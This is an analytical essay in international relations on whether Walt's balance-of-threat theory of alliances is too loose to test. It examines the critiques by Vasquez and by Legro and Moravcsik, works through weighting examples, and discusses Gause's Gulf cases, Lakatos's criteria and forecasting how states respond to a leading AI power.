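# Is balance-of-threat theory too loose to test? The criticism, the replies, and predictions about an AI leader

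## What balance-of-threat theory says and what its critics mean by loose

Balance-of-threat theory is an account of why states form alliances. Stephen Walt, an American political scientist, proposed it in an article, *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), and developed it in a book, *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argues that states tend to ally against the state they find most threatening, which need not be the most powerful one. The theory grew out of realism, the school of thought that explains world politics chiefly through power and the search for security. Critics have long suspected that the theory can fit any outcome, because a threat depends partly on what other states believe about a country's intentions.

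Realists begin with anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states. A country that fears its neighbour has no higher authority to protect it, but it can build up its own strength or look for allies, who need have nothing in common with it except an enemy. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, gives the example of the Thirty Years' War, in which the Dutch Republic, Sweden and France all opposed the Habsburg rulers of Spain and the Holy Roman Empire.

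A state that faces a dangerous power can resist it, by arming or finding allies, or join it. Scholars call resisting balancing and joining bandwagoning. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, describes what follows if either one is the norm. If states mostly bandwagon, a small local defeat can cascade through the system as one country after another changes sides. If they mostly balance, each region tends to correct itself, and a prudent great power can limit its commitments to the places where its core interests lie. Aggressors also have to guess how other states will respond. According to Walt's book, Napoleon and Hitler underestimated the cost of their wars because both expected likely opponents to give in.

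### From power to threat

Walt was revising the work of his teacher at Berkeley, Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the most influential modern statement of balance-of-power theory. *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (Vasquez 1997) quotes Waltz's central proposition in full. It says that balance-of-power politics prevails wherever only two conditions are met, that the order is anarchic and that its members wish to survive. Waltz thought that states that are free to choose will join the weaker side, because the stronger side endangers them, and that balances therefore tend to form even if no state sets out to create one. He did not claim that balancing keeps the peace, since states sometimes have to fight in order to balance.

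Walt accepted that balancing is the normal response, and his 1985 article gives two reasons for it. A state risks its own survival if it lets a would-be dominant power grow too strong, and allying with that power means trusting in its continued good will. Joining the more vulnerable side also gives the newcomer more influence, because the weaker side needs the help more.

Walt doubted that states look at power alone. In the First World War, by the figures in his book, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia dropped out and the United States came in, the Allied share rose to 51.7 per cent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1. If states joined the weaker side, some should have drifted towards Germany.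 A defender of Waltz could answer that frightened states like a margin of safety, but these are very wide margins. The Cold War puzzled Walt for the same reason, because the richer and stronger superpower also had the richer allies.

His answer was that states balance against threat, and that power is one part of threat. The theory has four elements:

- Aggregate power, meaning the total resources a state can draw on. George Kennan and Walter Lippmann, two American writers on strategy, worried after 1945 about any single state gaining control of the industrial centres of Europe and Asia.
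- Geographic proximity. Kautilya, the ancient Indian writer on statecraft, classed a king on the conqueror's border as an enemy and the king on that enemy's far side as a friend.
- Offensive capabilities, meaning forces suited to attack. Germany's new battle fleet alarmed Britain before 1914 in a way that the German economy by itself had not.
- Perceived aggressive intentions. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was a minor power, yet by the mid-1980s it had brought on American and French military action and economic sanctions from many countries.

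Perceived intent is what other states believe a state means to do with its power, and that belief can be wrong. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru saw China as a fellow Asian country newly free of imperial interference, so he did not treat it as an urgent danger. The two countries went to war in 1962. A theory based on China's actual aims would predict Indian balancing in the 1950s, but one based on Nehru's beliefs would not.

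Walt also allowed for exceptions. Slantchev (2001), in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*, lists three conditions under which Walt expects bandwagoning. The first is that the state is too weak to add much to a defensive coalition but can still provoke the threatening power. The second is that it has no available allies. The third arises in wartime, when the outcome already looks certain and a state wants to be on the winning side. Finland's accommodation of Moscow after 1944 illustrates the first two. Finland chose this policy because, as its long-serving president Urho Kekkonen argued, an alliance with a great power would only oblige it to watch the Russian border, where the enemy would overrun it first, and would give it no say in the decision for war or peace.

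### The evidence from the Middle East

Walt tested the theory mainly on Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979. He counted as an alliance any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between two or more states. He classed alignment against the prevailing threat as balancing and alignment with it as bandwagoning. In 1955, for example, Iraq sought regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and aligned with Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt. Jordan did too, but according to Slantchev's summary, Nasser intimidated it into accepting his lead, which looks closer to bandwagoning. Success then made Nasser a greater threat to his neighbours than Iraq was. By 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan, with American encouragement, had broken with Egypt and formed a counter-alliance with Iraq.

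Walt found that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning across the whole period. The states that bandwagoned were typically small or lacked useful allies, and they hoped the threatening power would soften. A state's offensive capabilities and aggressive intentions made others more likely to combine against it. The superpowers chose partners to balance each other, while the regional states mostly ignored the global balance and reacted to one another. Walt also checked some rival explanations and found that shared ideology had a modest effect. Pan-Arabism, which called for unity under a single leader, divided its followers more than it united them. Foreign aid and political penetration (one state's manipulation of another's domestic politics) had little effect on their own.

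This is respectable evidence that something other than raw power influences alliances. Walt extended the argument to the alliances of the two superpowers, but the evidence still comes mainly from one region over 25 years. Vasquez points out that Walt had not shown the same pattern among the major states of modern Europe, the main setting for balance-of-power theory.

### Four complaints that go by one name

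People who call the theory loose usually mean one of four things. Each complaint requires different evidence, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The most practical complaint is that Walt names four elements of threat but doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. If one neighbour is rich and distant while another is poor, close and heavily armed, users of the theory must decide for themselves which is the greater threat. A theory is indeterminate when it yields no single prediction until its user adds something it does not supply. Similarly, someone who wants to rent the best flat, judged by price, size and distance from work, can't choose between a cheap flat far away and an expensive one nearby until he decides how much an hour's travel is worth to him.

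Another difficulty, besides the missing formula, is that the same element of threat can push different states in opposite directions. Walt notes that where attack seems to have the advantage over defence, great powers will balance more vigorously and weak states will bandwagon more often. A researcher therefore can't make a single forecast from a rise in a rival's offensive capabilities without first settling which states count as weak and which of them have allies within reach.

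Waltz's balance-of-power theory also has a gap. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, observe that it concerns properties of the international system, such as the recurrence of wars and of balances, whereas the people who apply it usually have more specific questions. Under multipolarity, when there are several great powers, a threatened state may tie itself tightly to an ally or leave the fighting to others, and balance-of-power theory alone does not settle which. A critic who goes back from threat to power therefore still faces the problem.

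A theory can be indeterminate without being unfalsifiable, although the two words are often used together. A theory is falsifiable if it names in advance some possible observation that would count against it. "The number 12 bus always comes within ten minutes" is falsifiable because a longer wait would disprove it, but "The bus comes when the traffic allows" is not, unless someone specifies what traffic would allow. The flat-hunter's rule is indeterminate between many pairs of flats, but he still breaks it if he takes a flat that is more expensive, smaller and further away than another on offer. Whether Walt's theory forbids anything comparable has to be checked case by case, since its lack of weights does not settle the question.

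A second complaint is about the theory's origin. Waltz had predicted that states would balance against power, and Walt found that they often do something else. Vasquez calls this a clear falsification of Waltz, which Walt then presented as a "refinement". In Vasquez's view, the new phrase, balance of threat, made an awkward finding sound like support for realism. His standard comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a revised theory predicts anything new or only accommodates the evidence against the old one. Vasquez's main target is realism as a family of theories. If one realist can cite balancing against power as support, another can cite balancing against threat, and a third (Schweller, who widened bandwagoning to include siding with the stronger state for gain) can cite bandwagoning, it is hard to see what could count against the family. But even if this argument succeeds,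 Walt's own claim could still be testable, because the argument does not show that that claim fits every outcome.

Another question is whether perceived intent is a realist cause at all. As Vasquez reads Waltz and Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, power itself is the danger, because nobody can know when a strong state will use its strength. Other states must therefore guard against it whatever its current intentions seem to be. Ideology, political systems and past conduct all shape beliefs about intentions, so if a theory relies heavily on those beliefs, a sceptic may ask what is left for realism to explain. This is partly a dispute over a label, and a forecaster could lose it and still have a theory that works, though she would then need to explain where perceptions of intent come from.

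The last complaint, that the evidence can be circular, should worry a user of the theory most. An analyst argues in a circle if he decides that a state must have looked aggressive because its neighbours formed an alliance against it, and then cites the alliance as confirmation of the theory. The fault is in how he gathered the evidence, so he can correct it, but only with some sign of perceived intent that does not depend on the alliance. Walt's main test is exposed to this risk because he was writing history, and anyone who judges how threatening Nasser looked in 1956 already knows what Saudi Arabia did in 1957.

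Walt's own later assessment of the theory has the same problem, because it explains responses that he had already seen. Interviewed for Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), he said that the theory was holding up reasonably well, though he added that he was probably not the most objective judge. He cited the overwhelming coalition against Iraq in 1991, the decisions of Sweden and Finland to join NATO, and the stronger balancing against China in Asia since Xi Jinping became president. Finland had accommodated a powerful Soviet Union but joined an alliance against a weaker Russia, which Walt attributed to Russia now looking more dangerous and readier to take risks. That explanation is plausible, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is evidence of intent that does not depend on what Finland did next, but he offered it after Finland had acted.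 Walt also explained a response after the fact in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), where he wrote that nobody should be surprised at the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats.

An AI leader here means the state whose firms and agencies hold the most capable AI models and the computing power behind them. Anyone forecasting how other states will respond to such a leader has to decide in advance how much distance still matters when power comes from software and data centres, whether a capable but trusted leader is more threatening than a less capable but feared rival, and which governments are weak enough to bandwagon. Above all, the forecaster has to establish what other states believe about the leader's intentions before there is any alliance, export ban or crash programme from which to infer those beliefs.

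## Checking whether the theory rules anything out

Walt acknowledged that his theory does not assign weights to the sources of threat. In *The Origins of Alliances* he wrote that nobody can determine "a priori" (before looking at the facts) which sources "will be most important in any given case". *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (Legro and Moravcsik 1999) cites page 22 of the book for this sentence and builds its charge of indeterminacy around it. Walt thought perceived intent was likely to be especially important, which fits his example of Libya. But he did not say how much extra weight intent should get, or whether a reputation for restraint could cancel out a very large army.

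Walt's concession has two possible readings. The weights may be the same everywhere but not yet measured, in which case the theory is unfinished and each new case would help to narrow them down. Or the weights may change from one case to the next, as his phrase "in any given case" suggests. The second reading is much worse for him, because an analyst could then explain each alliance with whatever weights happen to fit it.

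### Legro and Moravcsik's argument

Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik, two American political scientists, judge a school of thought by how well it excludes rival explanations. They begin with what Walt added to balance-of-power theory. An observer can measure economic resources, military technology and geography without asking anyone's opinion, but perceived intent can change while everything material stays the same. For example, a neighbour may look harmless a month after a change of government, even though none of its tanks have moved.

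Legro and Moravcsik then point out that in nearly every account of alliances, states line up against somebody they consider dangerous, and they ask why else a rational government would form a military alliance. Liberal scholars, who stress domestic politics, expect states to balance against aggressors. Scholars who stress shared beliefs expect balancing wherever governments think it works. Since "aggressive intentions" can cover most of these reasons, Legro and Moravcsik conclude that Walt's theory rules out almost no cause of balancing except irrational, altruistic or incoherent behaviour.

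The missing weights make this worse when power and intent point to different states as the main threat. Legro and Moravcsik's example is Europe in the Cold War, arguably the most important set of alliances in the twentieth century. One West European country after another sided with the United States, although power alone would have predicted that they would join the weaker Soviet Union against it. Walt explains this by saying that the Soviet Union was close and looked aggressive, while the United States was far away and did not. Legro and Moravcsik ask how anyone could judge, even in principle, whether this confirms the theory. If Italy and France had aligned with Moscow, an analyst could have said that America's enormous power outweighed the other elements, and the theory would have survived that outcome too.

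They also doubt that Walt gave rival theories a fair chance. In their view, his test ruled out only a crude version of the ideological explanation, in which governments ally with others that profess the same doctrine. He treated the more common claim, that states ally against ideologies they see as aggressive, as part of perceived intent. The Soviet Union allied with leftist governments in the Middle East and the United States did not, but Walt declined to call these alliances ideological because neither superpower demanded changes in its allies' domestic policies.

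Even the material elements can be stretched to cover prestige. Legro and Moravcsik quote a passage in which Walt describes the main source of power in the Arab world as the ability to manipulate how other Arab elites see oneself and one's rivals. He therefore counts political attacks on an opponent's legitimacy as a form of balancing. Prestige is much harder to measure than steel production, though Walt's description may well be accurate for Nasser's Egypt.

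The argument contains two charges, and Legro and Moravcsik care more about the first. In a footnote they say that their complaint is not simply indeterminacy but that "threat" covers nearly all the rival explanations, which supports their larger claim that the theory is no longer realist. The weights should worry a forecaster more, because a theory can group many motives under one word and still make definite predictions about behaviour. For example, a doctor who says that people with a high fever usually seek help, whatever caused the fever, has not diagnosed anyone, but a survey could prove her wrong.

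Legro and Moravcsik also write that Walt convincingly demonstrates that states form alliances mainly to balance. That praise is hard to reconcile with the idea that his theory excludes almost nothing. If most of the governments in his Middle Eastern sample had joined the state that threatened them, he would have been wrong. The theory rules out general bandwagoning, provided that the analyst can identify the threatening state without looking at the alliances. The indeterminacy charge is strongest in the narrower set of cases where different elements of threat point to different states as the most threatening.

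### A worked example

A small calculation illustrates how much depends on the weights in those cases, though Walt proposed no such formula. Suppose a government wants to know which of two states, L and C, threatens it more. Its analysts score both states from 0 to 1 on each element. L is rich and heavily armed, but it is far away and few people in the capital think it means harm. C is weaker, closer and widely distrusted.

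| | L | C | L minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Geographic proximity | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Offensive capabilities | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Perceived aggressive intentions | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Threat with equal weights | 0.525 | 0.625 | −0.1 |
| Threat with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.58 | +0.14 |

With equal weights, C is the greater threat. If the analysts instead give power and offensive capabilities 0.4 each and the other two elements 0.1 each, L is the greater threat, even though nothing about L or C has changed. The theory therefore predicts that the government will look to L for help against C under the first set of weights, and to C for help against L under the second.

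Let *s* be the combined weight of power and offensive capabilities. If the four weights sum to 1, proximity and intent together weigh 1 − *s*. L's lead over C is then 0.3*s* − 0.5(1 − *s*), which simplifies to 0.8*s* − 0.5, so L scores higher than C only if *s* is greater than 0.625. (C's score with equal weights is also 0.625, by coincidence.) The analysts therefore only have to agree on whether power and offensive capabilities together deserve more than five eighths of the total weight, not on each of the four weights.

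Suppose Walt's remark about intent means only that intent weighs at least as much as any other single element. For L to come out ahead, power and offensive capabilities must together weigh more than 0.625, so the heavier of the two must weigh more than 0.3125. Intent must weigh at least as much as that, which leaves less than 0.0625 for proximity. Anyone who accepts this reading of Walt and gives proximity a weight of more than 0.0625 must therefore predict that the government will treat C as the main danger.

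A user of the theory has to choose how to combine the scores as well as how to weight them. Adding is one option, but distance may work by weakening the effect of an army, in which case it makes more sense to multiply. If the analysts multiply the four scores, C comes to 0.147 and L to about 0.029, so C is roughly five times as threatening. Multiplying also implies that a state nobody suspects of hostile intent is no threat, however strong it is, which Waltz would have rejected outright.

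The theory could still be tested if the rule stayed the same from case to case. Suppose the analysts add the scores, and the government sides with L against C. They learn that *s* is no higher than 0.625 for that government. Suppose the government later balances against another strong, distant and trusted state, which would be the greater threat only if *s* were above 0.7. No single set of weights fits both decisions, so at least one of the scores, the formula or the theory must be wrong.

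Cold War Europe can be used in the same way. If the theory is right, the Soviet Union's proximity and apparent hostility outweighed America's lead in power for West European governments. An analyst can apply that weighting to another region and see whether it predicts the alliances there. This answers Legro and Moravcsik's question about the case, but only if the analyst sets the weights in one region and keeps them the same in the next.

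### Two predictions that need no weights

Some predictions hold whatever the weights are, as long as each element has some positive weight. If one state scores higher than another on every element, it must be the greater threat. Governments should then tend to balance against it, and should not join it against the lesser threat. If a state's score rises on one element while the others stay fixed, balancing against it must not fall.

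Both predictions come with Walt's exceptions, chiefly weak states with no ally in reach. The analyst has to exclude these states in advance, using a stated rule about size and available allies. If she waits to see which states give in and then calls them weak, the prediction is worthless as a test. She must also score the threat from one particular state's position, since proximity and perceived intent differ from state to state. Because Walt claims only a tendency, a single contrary case would not refute him, but a run of them should.

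A rough calculation, not a count of historical cases, suggests that most pairs of states fail the first condition. If scores on the four elements were unrelated, one state would lead on all four in about one pair in eight. But power and offensive capabilities tend to go together, because rich states can usually afford large forces. If they always went together, the figure would rise to one in four.

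The pairs that pass are often the least interesting, because the answer is obvious without the theory. Russia, for example, is clearly more threatening to Estonia than Belarus is. Cold War Europe fails because the United States was more powerful, but the Soviet Union was closer and most Western governments saw its intentions as more aggressive.

The second condition is even rarer if applied strictly, because the elements seldom change one at a time. Germany's battle fleet added to its offensive capabilities before 1914 and also made it look more hostile. Finland's application to join NATO in May 2022 may not meet the condition either. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made its intentions look more aggressive, and the border had not moved, but the Russian army had just failed to take Kyiv, so Finnish estimates of its offensive capabilities may well have fallen.

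A looser and more useful version of the prediction is that balancing will not fall if at least one element of threat rises and none falls. This covers many arms build-ups and crises, but not cases where a state grows stronger while successfully reassuring its neighbours.

The theory also implies that states should not balance more against a country whose power and apparent hostility are both falling. The end of the Cold War seems to count against Walt here. In discussing another scholar's account of it, Legro and Moravcsik ask why East European governments did not move towards the Soviet Union as it declined and mellowed. Those governments instead broke away, and by 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had joined NATO.

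A defender of Walt can answer that these countries were not free to choose their allies before 1989. This is a good answer, because Soviet troops enforced the earlier alignment, but it means a forecaster must say in advance which governments are free to choose. The case also shows that some evidence does not easily fit the theory, so the claim that the theory fits any outcome goes too far.

### What the Gulf suggests about the weights

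The other approach is to estimate the weights from what governments did when the elements pointed to different threats. F. Gregory Gause, an American specialist on the international politics of the Gulf, did this in his 2003 article "Balancing What?", which examines the alliance choices of Jordan, Syria and Saudi Arabia in the Gulf between 1971 and 1991. Iran and Iraq, both strong states, competed there, so the other governments had to decide which to fear more.

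Their choices often looked odd. *Honoring F. Gregory Gause, III's scholarship at an Age of Upheaval* (2026), an essay on the article's influence, says Gause explained them by regime survival. Rulers worried most about foreign states that could bring them down at home. They therefore gave perceived intent more weight than power, proximity and offensive capabilities. The intent they feared was directed at their hold on office more than at the country's territory.

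The Iranian revolution of 1979 shows why the period is useful for testing the theory. Purges and the loss of American support left Iran's armed forces weaker than they had been under the shah, while its distance from Saudi Arabia had not changed. But the shah had been a fellow monarch, whereas the new government denounced monarchy and appealed directly to its neighbours' subjects. Saudi Arabia had tolerated Iran under the shah, but it helped to pay for Iraq's war against Iran after the revolution, even though Iran was now weaker. If the Saudis were balancing against threat, the rise in hostile intent must have mattered more to them than the fall in military strength.

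The drawback of Gause's answer is that it changes who is under threat. Walt usually writes about threats to states, whereas a regime-survival account is about threats to the people who run them. In the crisis of 1990–91, Jordan's King Hussein declined to join the coalition against Iraq because Iraq's cause was very popular with his subjects. Joining might have made Jordan safer from Iraq but increased the king's risk of unrest at home. An analyst who counts his decision as balancing against threat should state that they have added domestic unrest to the four elements of threat.

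Rulers can also misjudge these dangers. *Threats and Threat Perceptions in the Persian Gulf Region* argues that Gulf leaders tend to overestimate how easily outsiders could threaten them by meddling, and to underestimate their own resources. A forecaster who scored only foreign states' real capacity to cause unrest would therefore underestimate how strongly these governments respond.

Gause (2017) applied the same idea to the years after the Arab uprisings of 2011 in *Ideologies, Alignments, and Underbalancing in the New Middle East Cold War*. Iran had gained more than any other state from the region's upheavals since the Iraq War of 2003, but Gause found that its neighbours had formed no effective alliance against it. Instead, they built up their own forces and cultivated armed groups and other non-state allies. Gause explains in a summary for Political Science Now that Israel should have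 joined the Sunni states on grounds of power, but the Palestinian conflict made open alignment with Israel domestically impossible for those governments. The rulers of Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey also disagreed about the role of Islam in politics and saw one another as rivals.

Gause explained the missing alliance with a variant of balance-of-threat theory that emphasises ideology and regime security. But in an earlier commentary he had written that, by balance-of-threat logic as well as balance-of-power logic, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Israel should have joined together against Iran. The same expert thus drew opposite predictions from the theory, depending on which elements he stressed. This is a very good real example of what Legro and Moravcsik were complaining about.

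Gause's second set of weights matches what he had found for 1971–1991, so he did not invent it to explain this case. Someone who accepted the 2003 article could have predicted that no alliance would form. Even the prediction from power was less obvious, because Saudi Arabia alone had an estimated defence budget about eight times Iran's in 2015.

Saudi Arabia's hostility to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement with branches in many Arab countries, is a more extreme case. *Overlapping Contests and Middle East International Relations* traces it to the Brotherhood's populist political participation, which threatens the religious doctrine of absolute obedience to the ruler that supports the monarchy. The Brotherhood commands no army, so it would score close to zero on offensive capabilities and, if analysts multiplied the scores, would hardly count as a threat. The Saudi government plainly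 saw it as a threat, which is a reason to doubt the multiplying rule, at least for rulers who feel insecure.

### Whether the result carries beyond the region

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying Gause's result outside the Gulf. In *The International Relations of the Persian Gulf*, Gause himself treats the Gulf as a distinct regional security complex, a group of states whose security problems are so entangled that scholars should study them together. Many of these states share a language and a religion, so a hostile government can speak directly to its neighbours' subjects. Several rulers also had good reason to fear a coup or a revolution. A government that expects, at worst, to lose the next election has much less to fear from a foreign broadcast.

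The weights do not seem to hold steady even within the region. Darwich (2019), in *Threats and Alliances in the Middle East*, compared Saudi and Syrian choices during the Iran–Iraq War, the Lebanon War of 2006 and the Gaza War of 2009. Identity dominated the perception of threat in some cases and material power in others. Her study looks for the conditions that determine which one dominates, which is more promising than looking for a single set of weights. A forecaster can use those conditions if they are visible before the alliance forms. Otherwise, the weights can still change with each case.

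Some evidence from outside the Middle East suggests that ideology can hinder balancing. The political scientist Mark Haas argues that when several ideological camps compete, leaders find fewer partners acceptable and balance less efficiently. His main example is the reluctance of conservative politicians in Britain and France to ally with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Britain and France were large, established states, so the effect is not confined to unstable monarchies. The example shows that ideology can make an ally unattractive, but not that regime survival outweighs power and distance in general.

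Work on European great powers points in nearly the opposite direction. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, Frendem (2016) tries to predict alliances from relative power and geography alone, which in effect gives perceived intent no weight. He argues that a great power faces two dangers: a would-be dominant state that might subjugate everyone, and neighbours that might take its territory. Balancing against the would-be dominant state uses up resources and may lead a hostile neighbour to ally with it. Joining that state gives protection from neighbours but makes domination more likely. Frendem expects a continental power to choose the less risky course, and to mix the two when both are dangerous.

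This exposes another gap in Walt's theory. Walt says a government should worry about the most threatening state, but he says little about what happens when resisting that state increases the danger from the next one. Frendem tested his rules on European cases from 1683 to 1913 and reports that they predict the behaviour of individual states very accurately. But he wrote the rules knowing how the cases had turned out, and the cases end just before the two world wars and the Cold War, where Walt's argument relies most on intent.

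Gause and Frendem studied different kinds of states in different centuries, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Governments may give more weight to perceived intent when their rule is insecure and more to power and geography when it is secure, which would explain the contrast. Neither study tests that idea. A forecaster could still use it to choose a range of weights before the events she is forecasting, starting near Gause's for an insecure ruler and near Frendem's for a well-established great power. If her prediction changes within that range, she should publish the weight at which it changes along with the prediction.

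## Judging whether replacing power with threat was an advance

Fixing the weights in advance makes Walt's theory testable in a given case, but a forecaster should also ask how Walt arrived at it. He revised balance-of-power theory because it did not fit the alliances he was studying. Repairing a theory can lead to discoveries, but it can also just disguise a failure. A repair that merely fits the old cases gives no reason to trust the theory on a new one.

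### Lakatos's test

In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories by what each revision adds. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that scientists should give up a theory when observation contradicts it. Lakatos thought this was too simple, because a theory's defenders can always add an assumption or reinterpret a term. He called a revision theoretically progressive if it predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation then confirms at least some of its new predictions. He required both, and called a revision that failed either test degenerating.

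Astronomy has an example of each kind. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated its position. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later protected the theory in the same way when he explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by supposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found Vulcan, so only the first of his two defenses led to a successful new prediction.

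### Vasquez's four indicators

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, turned Lakatos's idea into four signs of degeneration. He found all of them in Walt:

- The revision mainly introduces a new concept, or rewords the old theory, to explain away contrary evidence. Vasquez says that nobody used the concept "balance of threat" until Walt introduced it with his findings.
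- The revision points to no new facts. In Vasquez's view, Walt's concept tells scholars only that states do not balance against power as Waltz expected, which was the evidence that had caused the trouble.
- The revision has no new claims that have passed a test. Vasquez concludes that Walt's theory has no more content than Waltz's, except that it now counts the contrary evidence as support.
- After several revisions, the family of theories contains contradictory predictions, so at least one of them is likely to pass any test. Vasquez argues that Walt's revision shrank the range of behaviour that could embarrass realists.

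The publication dates weaken the first point a little. Walt set out the four elements of threat in his 1985 article, two years before the book presented the Middle Eastern evidence in full. But the book grew out of his doctoral dissertation, so he probably knew most of those cases when he wrote the article.

Vasquez gives the most weight to the last indicator, and he illustrates it with a thought experiment. Suppose a scholar found that bandwagoning was more common than balancing, contrary to what Waltz and Walt both say. Vasquez asks whether realists would treat this as a problem or build yet another version of realism on it. He thinks Schweller did the latter. Schweller's "balance of interests" assumes that some states want gains more than security, which gives them good reason to join the stronger side. Vasquez argues that by adding bandwagoning to the two kinds of balancing, realists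 are in effect offering the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose."

Vasquez objects to the combined effect of separate decisions by different scholars, and he does not accuse Walt of bad scholarship. Each author was solving a puzzle in the way realists had taught him to. Vasquez also admits that nobody can prove a research programme is degenerating. Scholars have to decide which programmes are worth pursuing, and he thought the work on balancing deserved a warning.

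### The dispute over the test itself

The *American Political Science Review* printed Vasquez's article with replies from all its main targets. Vasquez answered them at length in *The Power of Power Politics* (1999), and *Realism and the Balancing of Power* (2003), which he co-edited with Elman, reprinted the exchange for students.

In *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) objected to using Lakatos's model as the standard before he defended his record. He said historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected the model. According to Vasquez, Walt also said that it would condemn nearly every research tradition in the social sciences, and that a revision that solves a puzzle is an advance even if it leads to no new facts.

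Vasquez answered that a programme fails the test only after repeated revisions have failed, which takes years, and that most theories do not fail it. To show that political scientists still respected Lakatos, he cited a colleague's finding that citations of Lakatos filled an average of 10.5 inches a year in the Social Science Citation Index between 1980 and 1995. This is weak evidence. *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, a Chinese-language article on how scholars of international relations misuse Lakatos, reports a search by Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, two political scientists who also replied to Vasquez. They found 100 journal articles on international relations or foreign policy that cited Lakatos between 1971 and 1997, and 84 of them did not discuss his method.

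Walt's objection does little to answer the criticism, because a philosopher can reject Lakatos's account of how science progresses and still see why a revised theory needs new evidence. If Walt changed the theory to fit a set of alliances, those alliances cannot test the new version, because they are guaranteed to fit it. Explaining past cases has some value, but it is sensible to see how well the theory predicts new ones before relying on it.

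Waltz defended realism in nearly the opposite way. He thought well of Lakatos, and E-IR, an online publication on international relations, quotes him as saying that Lakatos "demolishes the notion that one can test theories by pitting them against facts". He complained that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos by treating contrary facts as refutations. Waltz held that explanation is the final criterion of a good theory and that prediction is secondary. He also thought the result of any test is open to doubt, because researchers need theory to interpret facts.

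There is some truth in this, since a researcher has to decide what counts as power before she can say that a state balanced against it. But Waltz used the point very freely. When the historian Paul Schroeder reviewed European politics from 1648 to 1945 and found that balancing was far from the usual response to danger, Waltz called this evidence "irrelevant diplomatic lore". He had already belittled statistical work in his 1979 book. Vasquez reasonably asks what evidence would ever be good enough.

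The Elmans accepted Lakatos's criteria but disputed Vasquez's verdict. Lakatos expected scientists to protect a programme's core assumptions by adjusting the less central ones, and the Elmans saw Walt's revision as normal work of this kind. They also argued that scholars should keep a flawed theory until they have a better one. Vasquez replied that adjustment is normal but has to succeed, and that waiting for a better theory lets the dominant school stay dominant through inertia. A forecaster has more reason than a scholar to agree with the Elmans about keeping a flawed theory. She has to forecast with something, and a theory that is right six times out of ten is useful if the alternatives are right five times.

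### Testing a theory and testing a paradigm

A paradigm is a family of theories that share core assumptions. Vasquez's argument moves from Walt's theory to the realist paradigm, and the two need separate treatment. Take again the strong, distant and trusted state L and the weaker, closer and widely feared state C. A government that has to choose between them can give each theory a different result:

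| What the government does | Balance-of-power theory | Balance-of-threat theory | Realism, if any version will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies with C against L | Supports it | Counts against it | Supports it |
| Allies with L against C | Counts against it | Supports it | Supports it |
| Stays out of both camps | Counts against it | Counts against it | Supports it, if leaving the job to others is also a realist strategy |

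Evidence could refute either theory on its own. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally with a feared state against a stronger one that nobody fears, and balance-of-threat theory rules this out as a general pattern. Only the position in the last column cannot be refuted. Vasquez concedes the point when he writes that any single version of realism may be falsified while the paradigm survives. His fourth indicator is therefore evidence about realism as a whole, and it leaves open whether Walt's own claim is loose.

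Walt replied that disagreement among realists is a sign of health. He is partly right, because rival theories have to contradict each other somewhere, or no observation could decide between them. But disagreement becomes a problem when the same person is allowed to cite whichever theory happened to fit the outcome.

Suppose ten governments each choose between L and C by tossing a coin. Balance-of-threat theory then has a 56 in 1,024 chance, or about 5.5 per cent, of getting eight or more right. A realist who may pick either theory after seeing the results, but must apply it to all ten governments, doubles her chance of succeeding by luck to about 11 per cent. If she may switch theories from one government to the next, she will be right about all ten whatever they choose, so her success will not be evidence for either theory. Having two theories to choose from is therefore a small problem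 that a stricter test can correct, but switching between them case by case ruins the test.

#### Whether the versions really conflict

Schweller's reply suggests that Vasquez overstated the conflict among realist theories. Schweller said that his claim covered great powers that were not under threat and wanted to change the existing order, and that he had never claimed to refute the idea that balancing predominates. Vasquez softened one passage accordingly. In his article, he had described Schweller as finding bandwagoning more common than balancing. In his book, he changed the sentence to describe bandwagoning only as more common than Waltz or Walt suggest.

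If Schweller limits his claim in this way, he and Walt are mostly describing different states, and both can be right. A state with something to protect will usually seek allies against a threat, while one with nothing to lose may join the threatening state for a share of the gains.

Vasquez answers that several of Schweller's examples do not fit the limit. Italy and Japan in the Second World War were opportunists, but Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain were all in danger when they sided with Napoleon. Vasquez counts these cases against Waltz, but they also count against Walt unless one of his exceptions for weak or isolated states applies, which would be hard to argue for Russia.

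Christensen and Snyder tried to explain why the great powers tied themselves to reckless allies before 1914 but left the job of stopping Hitler to one another in the 1930s. They argued that governments stick tightly to allies when they think attack has the advantage, and pass the buck to others when they think defence does. They defended this as a useful refinement, but Vasquez thought it let realists count a famous failure to balance as another success for their theory.

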